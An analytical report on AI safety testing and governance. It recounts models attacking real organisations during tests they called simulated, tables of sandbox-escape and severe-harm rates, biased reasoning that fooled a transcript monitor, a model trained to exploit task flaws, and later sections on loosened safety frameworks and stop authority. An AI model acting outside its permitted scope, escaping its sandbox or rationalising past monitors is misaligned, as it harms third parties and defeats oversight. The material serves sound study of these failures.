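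Anthropic doesn't explain the misunderstanding, but it lists checks that could have caught the problem: verifying every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs as the tests ran, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. With two companies involved, each may have thought the other had done these checks. Rae and Alexander describe a similar gap in an Australian home insulation programme in which four workers died. The consultants who ran its risk assessment said they weren't experts in the risks and had only organised the process, while the officials said they had hired the consultants as experts.

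The assumption that the test range was isolated and its targets fictional was also why Anthropic had few other protections. The company had switched off Claude's usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities, which it later acknowledged is safe only if the range is sealed. Nobody outside the company raised the alarm, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the activity. The incidents might well have stayed unknown if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own.

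### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found the first three incidents within a day. It had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Claude could also have reached the internet in some tests that the search left out. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic came across a separate batch of affected transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR's investigation of the incidents. The January incident was in that batch.

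The first search had the same weakness as the tests it was checking, because it relied on Anthropic's beliefs about internet access. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which was a good reason to start with a narrow search. But its count of three covered only the places it had searched.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

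The second search provides much better evidence than the first, mainly because Anthropic stopped relying on its own list of connected tests. Finding the four known incidents again is a weaker check than it sounds. A search that catches each incident independently with probability *d* will catch all four with probability *d*⁴. That is still 5% when *d* is 47%, so a search that misses about half of such incidents can't quite be ruled out. Anthropic also designed the second search after it knew what the four incidents looked like.

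### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic had audited these models' behaviour before release and found nothing this serious. It now says it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could be completed only by leaving the permitted scope. Lemieux and Abouzeid found the same situation in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, where an agent found the legitimate route to its goal blocked and substituted its own.

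The audits also paid little attention to what Anthropic calls **biased reasoning**, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then explained away the evidence that the internet was real, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic had described milder examples in earlier system cards, but it hadn't closely tracked the behaviour or measured it across training runs, so it had no measurement that could have stopped a release.

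The assumption that known categories cover the danger tends to fail in this way. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and such a list is harder to make when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, which closes this gap, but the company expects others remain.

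Anthropic also had evidence that it didn't use. The attacks happened during its regular pre-release evaluations, in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The transcripts were evidence of how the model behaved as well as what it could do. Anthropic was apparently interested in the score, which would explain why nobody noticed for months that some of the machines were real.

### Has the test drawn out everything the model can do?

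A capability test can miss a dangerous ability because the testers didn't get the model to perform at its best. They may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A capable model then passes as harmless, which in the worked example means *u* is high.

Developers know about this problem, and switching off safeguards is one way to reduce it. It may still have led OpenAI to underestimate the model that broke into Hugging Face, though that could simply have been a bad forecast. Buhl and colleagues suggest allowing for the problem in advance. Their sample safety case leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and expires when the margin runs out. This is sensible, but the size of the margin also depends on a forecast.

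### When a model suspects a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it may be under test. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested, so a pass overstates how safe it will be in use. Anthropic saw a hint of this when it questioned Mythos 5 about the incident. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

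In the incidents themselves, Mythos 5 said repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its belief that it was in a test may have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause.

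Anthropic then built simulations to see how other models would behave. The table shows the proportion of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in a capture-the-flag exercise, such as breaking into a third party's system, and the proportion in which it tried to escape its sandbox during ordinary coding work.

| Model | In one of the four real incidents? | Severe harm in simulated exercise | Tried to leave sandbox |
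|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Yes (early version) | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | No | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | No | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | No | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 clearly did worse than the other models in the exercise. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had also attacked real organisations, did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newer models that Anthropic considers improved. In the sandbox test, the newer models were well ahead. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in every simulation, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

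Part of the mismatch may be because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and assumed it had permission. Anthropic warns against using these results to rank models precisely.

Evaluation awareness makes the results even harder to interpret. In every exercise run that ended in severe harm, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models might behave well on the real internet, or they might share the habit of concluding that things are fake when that is convenient. A simulation can't easily distinguish between these possibilities, and testing on the real internet would risk more victims. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

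### Models that grade models

Anthropic relied on its own models for much of this investigation. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, and a model scored the bias in other models' reasoning from 1 to 10. There is a good practical case for this, since a person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all.

A grader can share a weakness with the model it grades, or be swayed by that model's output. Anthropic tested a monitor that uses Opus 4.8 to review transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic is trying to make its monitoring more robust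 to such reasoning.

Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, and the company later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. So replacing the grader with a person doesn't solve the problem if that person also accepts the model's explanation without checking it.

A review by the same model can still be useful. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. At least for this kind of error, the information given to the reviewer may matter as much as the choice of model.

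Even so, a developer that uses its own model to answer a safety question needs independent evidence that the model can answer it. Anthropic says people who checked individual transcripts found the bias scores well calibrated, but it doesn't say how many they read or how often they disagreed. It also reports that its new monitors for blocking sandbox escapes reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new one would be. A better check would be to hide known examples of misconduct among ordinary transcripts and count how many the grader finds.

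### Stating the blind spots

Evaluators can reply that every test is imperfect, and that an imperfect test is still informative if they state what it can't detect. Demanding a perfect test would mean having no tests. In the worked example, the strong test misses one unsafe model in five, but a pass still cuts the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%.

Developers can also measure some blind spots. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried it out. This result is informative only because the simulation can provoke an attack in at least one model. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. A model with that attack rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten independent runs without attacking. Ten runs without an attack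 are therefore strong evidence against a model of that kind, but not against one that is dangerous for some other reason.

But evaluators can only state the blind spots they know about. Before July 2026, Anthropic could not have warned anyone that its sealed exercises were online. The failure in the 787's safety reports was more avoidable. They didn't identify the assumption that a fault in one cell would stay there, so reviewers had little reason to ask how GS Yuasa had tested it.

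A caveat also has to reach whoever makes the decision. During Columbia's last flight, engineers estimated the damage from the foam with a modelling program called Crater, although the piece of foam was far outside the program's validated range. Crater predicted dangerous damage. The engineers discounted this because they thought the program exaggerated, but they weren't confident. Most of that doubt was missing from the analysis by the time it reached the mission's managers, who took it as confirmation that the shuttle was safe.

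Rae and Alexander suggest studying how often safety work leads to a significant change in a design or operation. A developer could count and publish how often an evaluation result led it to delay a release, change the training or add a safeguard. A low count would be ambiguous, because the models might have been safe. Running the same evaluations on deliberately unsafe models, as Anthropic did with its altered Opus 4.8, would help show whether the tests could have detected a problem.

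## Safety rules that harden or are loosened

A test result changes what a developer does only if a rule attaches a consequence to it. Those rules are in the company's frontier safety framework, and companies wrote most of them before they had the models the rules describe, so some were bound to be wrong. A company can do harm by keeping a rule that no longer makes sense, or by dropping one just as it starts to matter. An outsider who sees only that a rule has changed can't tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding a burden.

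### Four ways a written policy can fail

In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described **goal displacement**, in which people treat following a rule as the aim and forget the rule's purpose. For example, an evaluation team might rush through poor tests to meet a deadline that was meant to help it catch dangers early.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them. If a policy would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it on paper and carries on as before. This lasting gap between policy and practice is called **decoupling**.

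Michael Power, a professor of accounting, wrote about the people who check such policies in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often can't judge specialised work, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into records that an auditor can inspect. An audit is a **ritual of verification** when it reassures people regardless of the state of the work.

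Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes **fantasy documents**, which are plans for events that nobody knows how to manage. Examples include plans to clean up a huge oil spill at sea and to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident. They mainly serve to persuade people that experts have the danger under control. A fantasy document would fail even if everyone followed it perfectly, unlike a decoupled policy, which might work if anyone followed it.

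Every real policy has faults, so these labels need some observation that separates them from an honest policy that is merely imperfect.

| Concept | What would point to it | What an honest but imperfect policy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | Staff obey the rule when they know that doing so defeats its purpose | Staff report the conflict, and someone changes the rule or records an exception |
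| Decoupling | Practice departs from the policy for a long time, and those who know change neither | Departures are brief, and the company records and corrects them |
| Ritual of verification | Reviewers would have approved the work whatever they found | Reviewers sometimes disagree about the risk itself |
| Fantasy document | The authors present a step as settled although nobody has ever managed it | The authors admit which steps nobody can yet perform |

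The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months. The company later concluded that this had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing", which is an early stage of goal displacement. In 2024 a team finished its tests three days late because it was improving them. Anthropic disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months.

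Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for a roughly yearly outside review that will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". On its own, that would be close to the ritual Power described. But METR has also examined the substance of Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that a ritual review would be unlikely to produce.

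Anthropic's recommendation for AI that can automate research is the part of its policy that most resembles a fantasy document. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that such models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but nobody knows how to make that argument for a highly capable model. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards would be enough. This admission is the best reason not to call the recommendation a fantasy, though the requirement remains so vague that a company could hardly break it.

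### Rules that outlast their reasons

Developers built their safety procedures around public release, so the procedures cover internal models less well. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), regular Risk Reports had to cover every released model, but an internal model only if Anthropic determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the released ones. Version 3.4 also requires a separate analysis within 30 days after Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model already analysed. The 30 days start only when Anthropic decides this, so staff could use a model for weeks or months before outsiders learned of the danger. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar gap, because a model rated High in capability needed safeguards only for release.

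A focus on released models can also hide how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who considered only public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, close to the doubling that Anthropic uses as its threshold.

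A fixed threshold can also stay in force after the developer has stopped believing the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. The company later said it had chosen this threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had specified, needed those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. Keeping the old rule for consistency would have required safeguards the company no longer thought necessary. OpenAI was slower, and kept most of a structure from December 2023 until the Hugging Face breach exposed its limits.

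Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 it set this at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain that researchers working twice as fast won't necessarily achieve.

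In July Anthropic changed the definition again. Under the new definition, it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of progress but everything else halved it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic argues that if the slowdown keeps cancelling the speed-up, there is little reason to expect runaway progress. That is reasonable if the slowdown lasts. But if it came from a temporary shortage of chips, progress could double as soon as the shortage ended, and Anthropic would have had no warning from the rule.

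Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a digest of AI news, the company also told investors in November that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened. If it again noticed only afterwards, the threshold would trigger any response too late.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

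Anthropic's original policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It became famous for requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

The company kept that pledge through three revisions but loosened several related rules. In October 2024 it dropped a requirement to leave a sixfold safety margin in computing power between the models it tested and a dangerous level, because its tests weren't good enough to measure such a margin. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee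 with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied ASL-3 to.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge itself. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

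This explanation had two weaknesses. First, Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a forecast, since it acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Second, the policy had included an exception for that situation since 2024, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception once it had evidence about a particular rival.

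thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic's best reply is that leaving in place a promise it no longer intended to keep would have been worse, because its policy would have been decoupled from its practice and the public would have had false assurance. This defends the honesty of the change, but it doesn't address the critics' main complaint that people had relied on the promise.

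Anthropic replaced the pledge with several weaker measures, including a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments". Some of these goals were substantial. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, three months early, and compared it with the efforts of hundreds of outside participants. Other goals were easy to meet, such as launching some research projects, which was one of the two goals that Anthropic declared achieved in April.

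Anthropic also kept a duty to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model that crosses the automated research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has to match them. It has no duty to delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. In that case it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

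The new policy faced its first real test within nine months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's share prospectus of 10 November as declaring the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models". A document about Anthropic's latest released model, dated the day before, had said that the model probably did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's overall progress. The current definition allows a decision based on expected progress, so in this respect it is stricter than a rule that requires proof that the threshold has been met.

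Anthropic would have had to stop under its old pledge unless it had the required safeguards ready, but the new policy let it choose, and it chose to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

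Anthropic was therefore stricter that month than its rules required, which is strong evidence against the view that it dropped the pledge so that it would never have to slow down. But the people who chose the delay can end it without breaking any promise. The company has told investors that it may rewrite the policy again, and any change to this threshold would now come after the threshold had been crossed.

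### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's danger from low to critical and could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. The April 2025 version removed the low and medium ratings and allowed OpenAI to release a model rated high if safeguards sufficiently reduced its risk. Both versions took safeguards into account, so the change was smaller than it looks.

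A new clause on competitors attracted more criticism. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and reduce how much its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only if it first confirmed that the danger had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

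These conditions make the clause better than its reputation. The duty to announce an adjustment is especially useful, because outsiders would know if OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the other conditions were met. Stelling and colleagues also warn that when several developers measure their risk against one another, all their standards can fall.

The change to safety drills got less attention but may have mattered more. In 2023 OpenAI planned to rehearse emergencies at least once a year, so that staff would develop "muscle memory" for fast-moving situations. In 2025 it gave these drills lower priority, saying it was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is valuable, but unlike a drill, it doesn't test the people who respond when the safeguards fail. Drills let people practise decisions like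 whether to let the run continue in June 2026 and when to stop another in September, though nobody can know whether they would have changed the first decision or shortened the delay in the second.

OpenAI published a list of its 2025 changes with brief reasons. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list left out one change. OpenAI had previously promised to test versions of its models that had received extra training for a particular purpose, but now promised this only for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it intended to release.

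OpenAI has tightened its rules by requiring a safety review before internal use, which directly addresses the gap that the July breach exposed. The full rewrite announced in August 2026 should make clear whether OpenAI will keep the clause on competitors and bring back the drills.

### Telling adaptation from erosion

Because competitors launch models so often, the comparison of revisions with launches that Barkett and colleagues proposed would reveal little. It is more useful to compare a revision with the moment when the old rule began to bind, meaning that following it would have made the company do something it would otherwise have avoided. Four questions then help to separate adaptation from erosion:

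1. Did the change come before or after the rule began to bind?
2. Who approved it?
3. Did the company publish its reason?
4. What safeguard replaced the old one?

| Change | Timing | Published reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (October 2024) | After staff had missed the deadline | Rushed tests were worse | A duty to show that models are well short of a threshold |
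| Anthropic no longer defines the next level's tests in advance (March 2025) | Seven weeks before its first ASL-3 model | Dangers don't come in neat levels | A review of all thresholds at each upgrade |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Eight days before its first ASL-3 model | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | None |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February 2026) | Two weeks after it said that a threshold was getting hard to rule out | Competitors would not stop | Reports, public goals and conditional delays |
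| OpenAI may adjust to competitors (April 2025) | Weeks after it said that its models were close to High in biology | A competitor's release raises everyone's risk | Four conditions |
| OpenAI gives drills lower priority (April 2025) | While the rule was in force | Continuous testing is more durable | Red-teaming of safeguards |

In every case, the developer approved the changes internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger, but the Trust can't block a change because the board only has to consult it.

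The timing looks bad for both companies, because most of these changes came shortly before a rule would have become burdensome, when the company could see this coming. An innocent explanation is that people find a rule's faults when it is about to matter, because nobody studies it closely before then. Anthropic complained in a note of 10 February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". This is a real defect, but the natural remedy for a subjective test is a wider margin of safety or an outside judge, and dropping the consequence of failing the test does not make it more objective.

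The timing of a change can fit both adaptation and erosion, so the best evidence is usually what replaced the old rule. The longer testing interval was adaptation, since it served the old rule's purpose better. The exclusion of insiders looks like small-scale erosion. Anthropic's reason is decent, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon is more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. But the company narrowed the standard just before having to meet it and added nothing to compensate.

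Removing the pledge to pause eroded the most important rule in the policy, even though Anthropic did it openly and added useful reporting. The reports provide more information about the danger, but they don't require anyone to stop. OpenAI's clause on competitors isn't erosion until the company uses it, and its conditions would make abuse fairly easy to see. Giving drills a lower priority was also erosion, because their replacement served a different purpose.

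### What the scores measure

The most detailed comparison of these policies is a December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two others checked the results.

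| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row combines the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. It is the most useful figure in the assessment because it shows that a company could score three times the median by copying what its peers have already promised. The low absolute scores are harder to interpret because they compare a young industry with standards that other industries took decades to develop. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

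The rankings depend heavily on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues graded only the documents. They checked whether a company promised a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold set far too high. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause.

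Readers can't detect decoupling from a document either. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on them. One missing report doesn't establish a lasting gap between policy and practice. It is more troubling that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, which Grok 4's results in cybersecurity tests exceeded, and that xAI left them out of the final version it published in August.

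## Who has the authority to stop a release or a training run

The companies' own leaders approved all of these rule changes and also decide how to apply the rules. When a model crosses a threshold, work stops only if somebody is able and willing to stop it.

### Advice, veto and stop-work authority

People who think a model is unsafe can have three kinds of power over it. If they can only give **advice**, someone else decides. If they have a **veto**, the work can't go ahead against their wishes. If they have **stop-work authority**, they can halt it at once and justify the halt afterwards.

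The difference between an adviser, a veto holder and someone with stop-work authority matters most when they are unsure. Work continues while an adviser hesitates, but it waits if it needs a veto holder's signature. Someone with stop-work authority can halt work already under way before the evidence is complete, and anyone who wants to continue then has to argue for a restart. Stop-work authority suits training runs, in which a model can do damage within hours and a short pause does relatively little harm. A veto suits releases, which companies plan in advance and can't fully undo.

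A veto is much weaker if a release can go ahead without the holder's approval. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model, but to do so it has to hear about the problem, understand it and step in before the launch.

The table shows who holds these powers over releases. The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta describe their rules of 2025.

| | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them | What is not public |
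|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his designate | The board | How often leaders have rejected the group's advice |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Who prevails if the two disagree |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and responsibility staff | Internal governance councils | Presumably Google's executives | Whether a council has ever refused a model |
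| Meta | Research and product reviewers | A leadership team | Presumably Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes | Who is on the team |

Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve companies' frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. In newer rules from November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions to move a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the group apparently doesn't have to see every decision.

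OpenAI has made more progress with stopping training runs. Its *Control Room* describes a system that cuts off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an order, and also stops the output if the system fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a researcher or a monitoring system can give the order. In September 2026, staff took two and a half hours to stop a run by hand, and the system should prevent the mechanical part of such a delay. It won't settle disagreements about whether to stop a run, and OpenAI has apparently not said whether a junior researcher may halt a senior colleague's run. OpenAI has also given no figures on how often anyone has used the system.

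OpenAI's leaders can stop work when they want to. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It is less clear what would happen if someone else wanted to stop and the leaders didn't. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". Fortune (2024) reports that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the effort. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Delaying a model is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, so staff might accept it. But the episode showed that the board's formal power had little effect without staff support.

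### Self-certification at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the aircraft, but Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis. This is **self-certification**, in which a company's own staff check its product on the regulator's behalf.

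Delegating this work was reasonable in principle, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. But Boeing chose and paid the representatives, and from 2009 it also managed them, whereas earlier ones had answered to the FAA. A US House committee later found that at least four of these representatives knew about a worrying simulator test and did not tell the FAA. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic".

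The FAA's engineers were independent of Boeing but lacked authority. Some objected that debris from a failing engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables, but their managers overruled them. An outside regulator is not enough if its managers can overrule their specialists for the manufacturer's convenience.

Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where companies define, conduct and enforce their own evaluations. An important difference is that most AI developers have had no regulator to delegate authority to them. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to the FAA and detailed standards to check against. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have neither, and apply a framework that their employer wrote. After the crashes, Congress changed the system in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who the representatives were and banning managers from interfering with them. For AI,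 governments would first have to create the standards and the regulator.

Boeing's experience is still relevant to who appoints the reviewers, because even an honest reviewer will find it hard to oppose a manager who controls her career. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its advisory group for only a year at a time.

### Warnings that leaders rejected

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September 2026) reports that two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives months before the Hugging Face breach because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

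This was a failure of authority rather than communication. These executives had the power to change the schedule, unlike the on-call staff who let the run continue in June 2026. OpenAI said the monitoring was missing because it had underestimated the model, but the report makes that explanation look incomplete, since at least two people had pointed out the gap.

The reporters saw the messages, so this is much better evidence than former employees' recollections. But the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how specific the warnings were, or whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have covered the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

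Other reports suggest that this wasn't an isolated case. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), employees first raised such concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The concerns reached the board, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. One complaint was that most of the company's code was in a single repository, where employees could look up projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls.

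In 2024, a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal reported that safety staff felt pressed to rush a new set of tests on GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The company said it hadn't cut corners, although the launch had been stressful for its teams. In a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. One of these procedures was a board, run jointly with Microsoft, that was supposed to review models before release. That could mean the board was weak or the models of the time were harmless enough to approve.

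### What happens when objectors leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to a declining organisation by leaving, which he called **exit**, or by staying and trying to change it, which he called **voice**. When people leave, managers can see that something is wrong but not what it is. Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality often leave first. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers switched to road transport, so few people were left to complain, and the government covered the lost revenue.

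A safety team can become less likely to object to a dangerous model when its most worried members resign. Suppose 20 people review such a model. Four of them are especially worried and would each object with a probability of 50%, while the other 16 would each object with a probability of 5%. If they decide independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one objects. If the four resign and the company replaces them with people like the other 16, the chance falls to 64%. The four would probably also have objected to safe models more often than their replacements, so managers may well find the new team easier to work with and consider it an improvement.

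Fortune (2024) reported that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up". In 2023, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike complained that safety had come second to products. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups.

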